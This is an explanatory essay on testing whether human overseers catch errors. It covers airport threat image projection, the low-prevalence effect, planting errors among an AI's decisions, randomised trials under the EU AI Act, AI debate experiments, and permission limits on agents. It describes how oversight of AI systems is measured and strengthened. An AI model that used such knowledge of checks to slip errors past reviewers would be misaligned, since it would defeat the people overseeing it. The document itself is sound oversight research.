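Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners had inspected at one European airport over four years. Some images are much harder than others, so a good screener can get a low score through bad luck. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners, with the rest due to chance. It rose with the number of images as a standard formula predicts:

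- reliability = n / (n + k)

Here n is the number of planted images per screener, and k is larger when luck matters more or when the screeners are more alike. The team's figures imply a k of about 40 in the first half-year and 81 in the last, which gives these results:

| Planted images per screener | Reliability, first half-year | Reliability, last half-year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
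| 350 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

Reliability fell because average scores had climbed above 90%, which left little difference between screeners. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had recognised images they had seen before. They consider a reliability of 0.7 enough for comparing groups but recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for an individual. In the last half-year, 82% of screeners had seen too few images for their scores to reach 0.8.

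The team also compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79% of them. The odds of catching an item were nearly 1.5 times as high for a screener whose TIP score was one standard deviation above average, which would raise 79% to about 85%. TIP scores are therefore related to how well screeners detect real items. But screeners caught a larger share of planted threats than of real items, so someone who scores 90% probably misses more than one real threat in ten.

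### Why people miss rare targets

The prevalence effect gives airports another reason to plant threats. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in images that resembled X-rayed bags. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. This effect depends on how rare the targets are, so it is separate from the decline over time on watch ("Watching a system that rarely fails").

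The effect disappeared when people could correct their last answer, so Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff suggested in 2007 that people had simply got into the habit of pressing "no". That explains some of the misses in easy searches. But Chen and Howe point out in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) that the effect persisted in harder searches even when people could change their answers.

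Many other experiments have found the effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one. Their criterion became stricter by 1.8 standard deviations (interval 1.5 to 2.1), while their sensitivity did not change significantly.

Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which suggests publication bias, and the team could get usable data for fewer than half of the qualifying comparisons. The true shift may therefore be smaller than 1.8, but bias is unlikely to explain all of such a large effect. The result is less certain for very rare targets. Most of the experiments used targets in 2% to 5% of images, while according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, only three or four in 1,000 women screened for breast cancer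 in North America have it.

Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. In a study published in 2013, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped mammograms with known results into radiologists' ordinary work over several months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, while radiologists who read the same cases in a session where half the women had cancer missed 12%. The setting also differed, so rarity may not account for the whole gap. Chen and Howe read data from this work as showing some loss of sensitivity, so a stricter criterion may not fully explain the misses on mammograms.

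Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifted more when people were told after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. An employer who displays "correct" each time a reviewer approves a good output might therefore make her less likely to object to a bad one. TIP largely avoids this because it doesn't send screeners a message for every harmless bag they pass.

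### Whether planting threats raises detection

The EDPS writes that TIP maintains vigilance, prevents complacency and reinforces learning. It cites a 2009 conference paper and a guidance document but gives no detection figures. The study by Buser and colleagues can't provide them because every screener in it worked with TIP, so there was no comparison group.

The most direct evidence is a comparison by Catchpole and colleagues, who found higher detection in airports that had adopted TIP than in those that hadn't. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), the source for this account, adds that data on TIP performance are classified. The comparison is weak evidence that TIP caused the difference, because airports that adopted it early may also have had better training or equipment.

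Laboratory experiments make the claim plausible. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the prevalence effect, and only one raised the detection of rare targets. That remedy was short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback, but it also raised false alarms. Chen and Howe report that sensitivity also improved when other studies used bursts with cervical cancer screeners and airport screeners.

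Becker and colleagues mixed planted targets into ordinary searches for a letter. In one of their four experiments, which tested 81 students, participants found 74% of the real targets when there were planted ones and 69% when there weren't. False alarms stayed below 2%. The team interprets this as participants getting better at telling targets from non-targets, but the same result could have come from participants being more willing to report a target. That would normally raise false alarms, but they were too rare here to show much change.

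Planting targets also takes time that a hospital or airport could use in other ways. Chen and Howe compared having two people read every image with having one person read each image and spend the time saved on extra images with planted targets. When the targets were blurred discs that resembled tumours, planting raised both hits and false alarms, and sensitivity was about the same. There were only 14 first readers, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed, but Chen and Howe did not recommend a clinical trial.

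Planting threats probably makes screeners catch more real ones, but also search some extra bags. An airport could test this by randomly assigning shifts to work with or without TIP and comparing the results of covert tests. The EDPS's claim about vigilance depends on such evidence. Even if planting threats has no effect on detection, TIP scores are still useful for measuring screeners if they predict covert test results.

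### Planting errors in an AI's output

Mitchell and colleagues recommend planted errors for people who oversee AI agents, and the EDPS suggests "simulated anomalies" as one kind of awareness checkpoint. An insurer whose staff review an AI's decisions on claims could proceed as follows:

- collect wrong decisions that the AI made in the past, and create others by altering correct ones
- insert them at random among the real decisions, in the same format
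- add decisions that experts have confirmed as correct, so that false alarms can be counted too
- remove every planted decision before it reaches a customer, whether or not the reviewer caught it
- show the reviewer what she missed straight away

The third step improves on the threat image projection (TIP) system that Buser and colleagues studied, which recorded no usable false alarm rate. Without that rate, the insurer would give its best score to someone who rejected everything.

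Real errors are usually too rare to measure how well a reviewer catches them. Suppose a reviewer checks 200 decisions a day and one in 1,000 is wrong. She will see one real error a week, and if she misses it, her employer may never find out. She would need about two years to see 100 of them. If her employer plants four errors a day, she will see 100 planted errors in five weeks.

The number matters because a small sample says little about one person:

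| Planted errors caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
| 320 of 400 | 80% | 76% to 84% |

After 20 planted errors, the employer can't tell whether the reviewer misses about 8% of errors or 40%. Changes are even harder to measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of errors caught from 80% to 70%, the employer would need about 290 planted errors before the change and 290 after it.

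Measuring a team's average error detection takes far fewer planted errors per person than measuring each reviewer's. If 20 reviewers each see 20 planted errors, the employer has 400 results, which give a precise average but still can't be used to rank individuals. In Anthropic's experiment "Decision fatigue and approval prompts for AI agents", each tester saw only one dangerous command, but there were enough testers to estimate the overall refusal rate at between about 12% and 16%.

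### Unrealistic faults and untested ones

Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) showed screeners a sample of 600 TIP images, and the screeners judged about a third of them unrealistic. In some of those, a bomb seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and in others a gun lay in plain view on top of a purse.

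The same researchers later measured how much this helped by having 83 screeners search these images (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025, *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*). Threats that lay at an odd angle to everything else in the bag were easier to find. The researchers estimate that without such images, the airport's miss rate for planted threats would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%. This distortion is small, but the estimate covers only one kind of flaw. An employer who plants faults in an AI's reports would have to check them for other giveaways, such as a date in the wrong format.

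Reviewers may also get better only at finding the kinds of fault their employer plants. In another of Becker and colleagues' experiments, students searched for two different letters. When every planted target was the same letter, they found more of that letter but no more of the other. Eye tracking in a later experiment showed that participants looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted more often. Chen and Howe describe an experiment in which putting a water bottle in 44% of bags did not help people find guns in 1% of them, although frequent tools did help people find rare tools.

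A company that plants only dangerous deletions should therefore not expect its programmers to notice when an agent leaks a password. Even if it plants many kinds of fault and keeps adding new ones, it can't plant a failure that nobody has thought of, so a high score shows only that reviewers catch known problems.

Planting errors also requires someone to decide which answers are wrong. In Australia's Robodebt scheme ("Whether an overseer can refuse"), the department thought it acceptable to average people's annual income. If it had tested its officers against its own rules, it would have counted an objection to averaging as a false alarm.

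### More false alarms, and surveillance

Planting four errors in 200 decisions raises the error rate a reviewer sees from 0.1% to about 2%, so her score measures how well she works when errors are that common. Chen and Howe note that the effect of a burst of frequent targets wears off within a few dozen images, so an employer can't plant errors for a month and assume the score will hold afterwards. To learn how reviewers perform when errors are rare, the employer would have to plant very few errors and combine results from many reviewers over a long period, much as Evans and her colleagues did with radiologists.

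Reviewers who expect more errors will also reject more good outputs. Suppose planted errors move the reviewer in "What oversight designs assume about people, and how those assumptions are tested" from a low willingness to flag (56% of bad outputs caught, 1% of good ones wrongly flagged) to her usual level (80% and 5%). With one bad output in 1,000, that means:

- extra bad outputs caught per 1,000: 0.80 − 0.56 = 0.24
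- extra good outputs flagged per 1,000: 4% of 999 ≈ 40
- false alarms per extra catch: 40 / 0.24 ≈ 170

An airport would accept 170 extra bag searches to find a bomb, but a company that checks an AI's meeting summaries wouldn't accept anywhere near that many extra checks to find an error.

Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who reports something suspicious and learns that it was not a planted image may wrongly assume the bag is safe. They recommend regular covert tests with real items partly for this reason. Similarly, when a person overseeing an AI flags a command and is told that it "was not a test", the command should be investigated.

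Planted errors can become a way to watch and punish staff. When pay depends on the score, reviewers have an incentive to learn what planted errors look like and search for those. A manager who disciplines someone for a score based on 20 errors may be punishing bad luck. An employer can avoid much of this by using team averages to improve the work, and by using individual results only for training until it has enough of them. It can also tell staff that it plants errors. Chen and Howe told participants about the planted targets, and the planted targets still made them more willing to report a target.

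### Requiring tests of oversight

An article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the AI Act was still a proposal, argued that the law should require proof that human oversight works. It recommended including randomised trials in the checks that high-risk systems must pass before sale. It also argued that nobody should use a system in its existing form if overseers could not prevent its biases, and that legislators should acknowledge that oversight may sometimes be impossible to get right.

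The final Act requires effective oversight but does not require randomised trials. The EDPS has since called for standard measures of how well overseers perform, so the idea of testing oversight still has support within the EU's institutions.

In such a trial, researchers would randomly assign cases to the AI alone or to the AI with a reviewer, and compare the errors that remain. A third group of cases could go to a person working without AI. Planted errors show only whether reviewers catch faults, while a trial also shows whether they overturn good decisions and whether combining AI with a reviewer works better than the alternatives. The American trial of a pretrial risk score ("Automation bias and Article 14 of the EU AI Act") shows that researchers can do this with real decisions.

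The main obstacle to a trial of human oversight is the number of cases it needs. Suppose a reviewer removes half of an AI's errors. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, a trial needs about 900 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If the AI is wrong in 0.1% of cases, the trial needs about 47,000 per group, and experts would have to establish the right answer in every case. A regulator could reasonably require a trial for systems that often make errors and accept a test with planted errors for systems that rarely do, as long as the test also counts false alarms. Either test would need repeating after a major change to the AI or to the reviewers' workload.

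### Debate experiments with human judges

Researchers can also test an oversight method before anyone depends on it. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a person judges which is right. They hoped that a person who couldn't find the answer alone could still recognise the better argument, because a false claim should be harder to defend than to refute.

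Whether that is true depends on the judges as well as the AI. For that reason, Irving and Amanda Askell argued in "AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" (2019) that researchers should run experiments on people. Language models were then too weak to debate well, so Irving and Askell suggested that people play the debaters too. A list of known biases could not have settled the question, because when one debater exploits a bias with a misleading argument, a skilled opponent might expose the argument or might exploit the same bias more effectively.

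The first results came in 2022, when Alicia Parrish and colleagues asked people hard questions about a long text they had little time to read and showed them arguments for two possible answers. Neither the arguments nor a round of rebuttals made people more accurate.

Later experiments had better results. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) let judges question human debaters, who could read and quote a text that the judges could not see. The judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they questioned a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. When Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters, human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help.

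These results suggest that debate can help people judge claims they can't check themselves. But the judges chose wrongly in about one case in eight, and the questions had known answers that a debater could support with a quotation. Judging such answers is easier than judging whether an agent's month of work on a company's software is sound. Today's models are much more capable than the debaters of 2024, and might be better at defending both true and false answers. Researchers would have to repeat the experiments with current models to find out.

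### Limits on what a system may do

Once an organisation has measured how many errors its reviewers miss, it can often reduce the harm from those errors more by restricting the AI than by improving the reviewers.

Suppose an AI agent that pays a company's bills makes ten wrong payments of $20,000 a year, and a reviewer catches eight. The company loses $40,000. If better training raises her catch rate to nine in ten, the company loses $20,000. If the bank instead rejects any payment by the agent above $500, the two payments she misses can cost at most $1,000. This takes more staff time, since a person must make all the larger payments.

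Similarly, an agent with permission only to read a database can't delete it, and a delay before a deletion becomes permanent gives people time to notice a mistake. These limits don't depend on the reviewer's attention, so they would be justified even if the prevalence effect and every other finding about attention were false. Uber gave up such a safeguard when it switched off Volvo's automatic braking and relied on the operator.

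Limits on what an AI may do are less useful when the harm comes from a wrong judgement. A hospital can stop an AI from prescribing a dangerous dose, but it can't use a permission setting to determine whether a shadow on a scan is cancer. A hiring system that may only recommend candidates can still recommend the wrong ones. In such cases someone has to judge the output, and planted errors are most useful for testing whether that person catches mistakes. To test a limit on payments or deletions, an engineer can instead have the agent attempt the forbidden action in a test environment.
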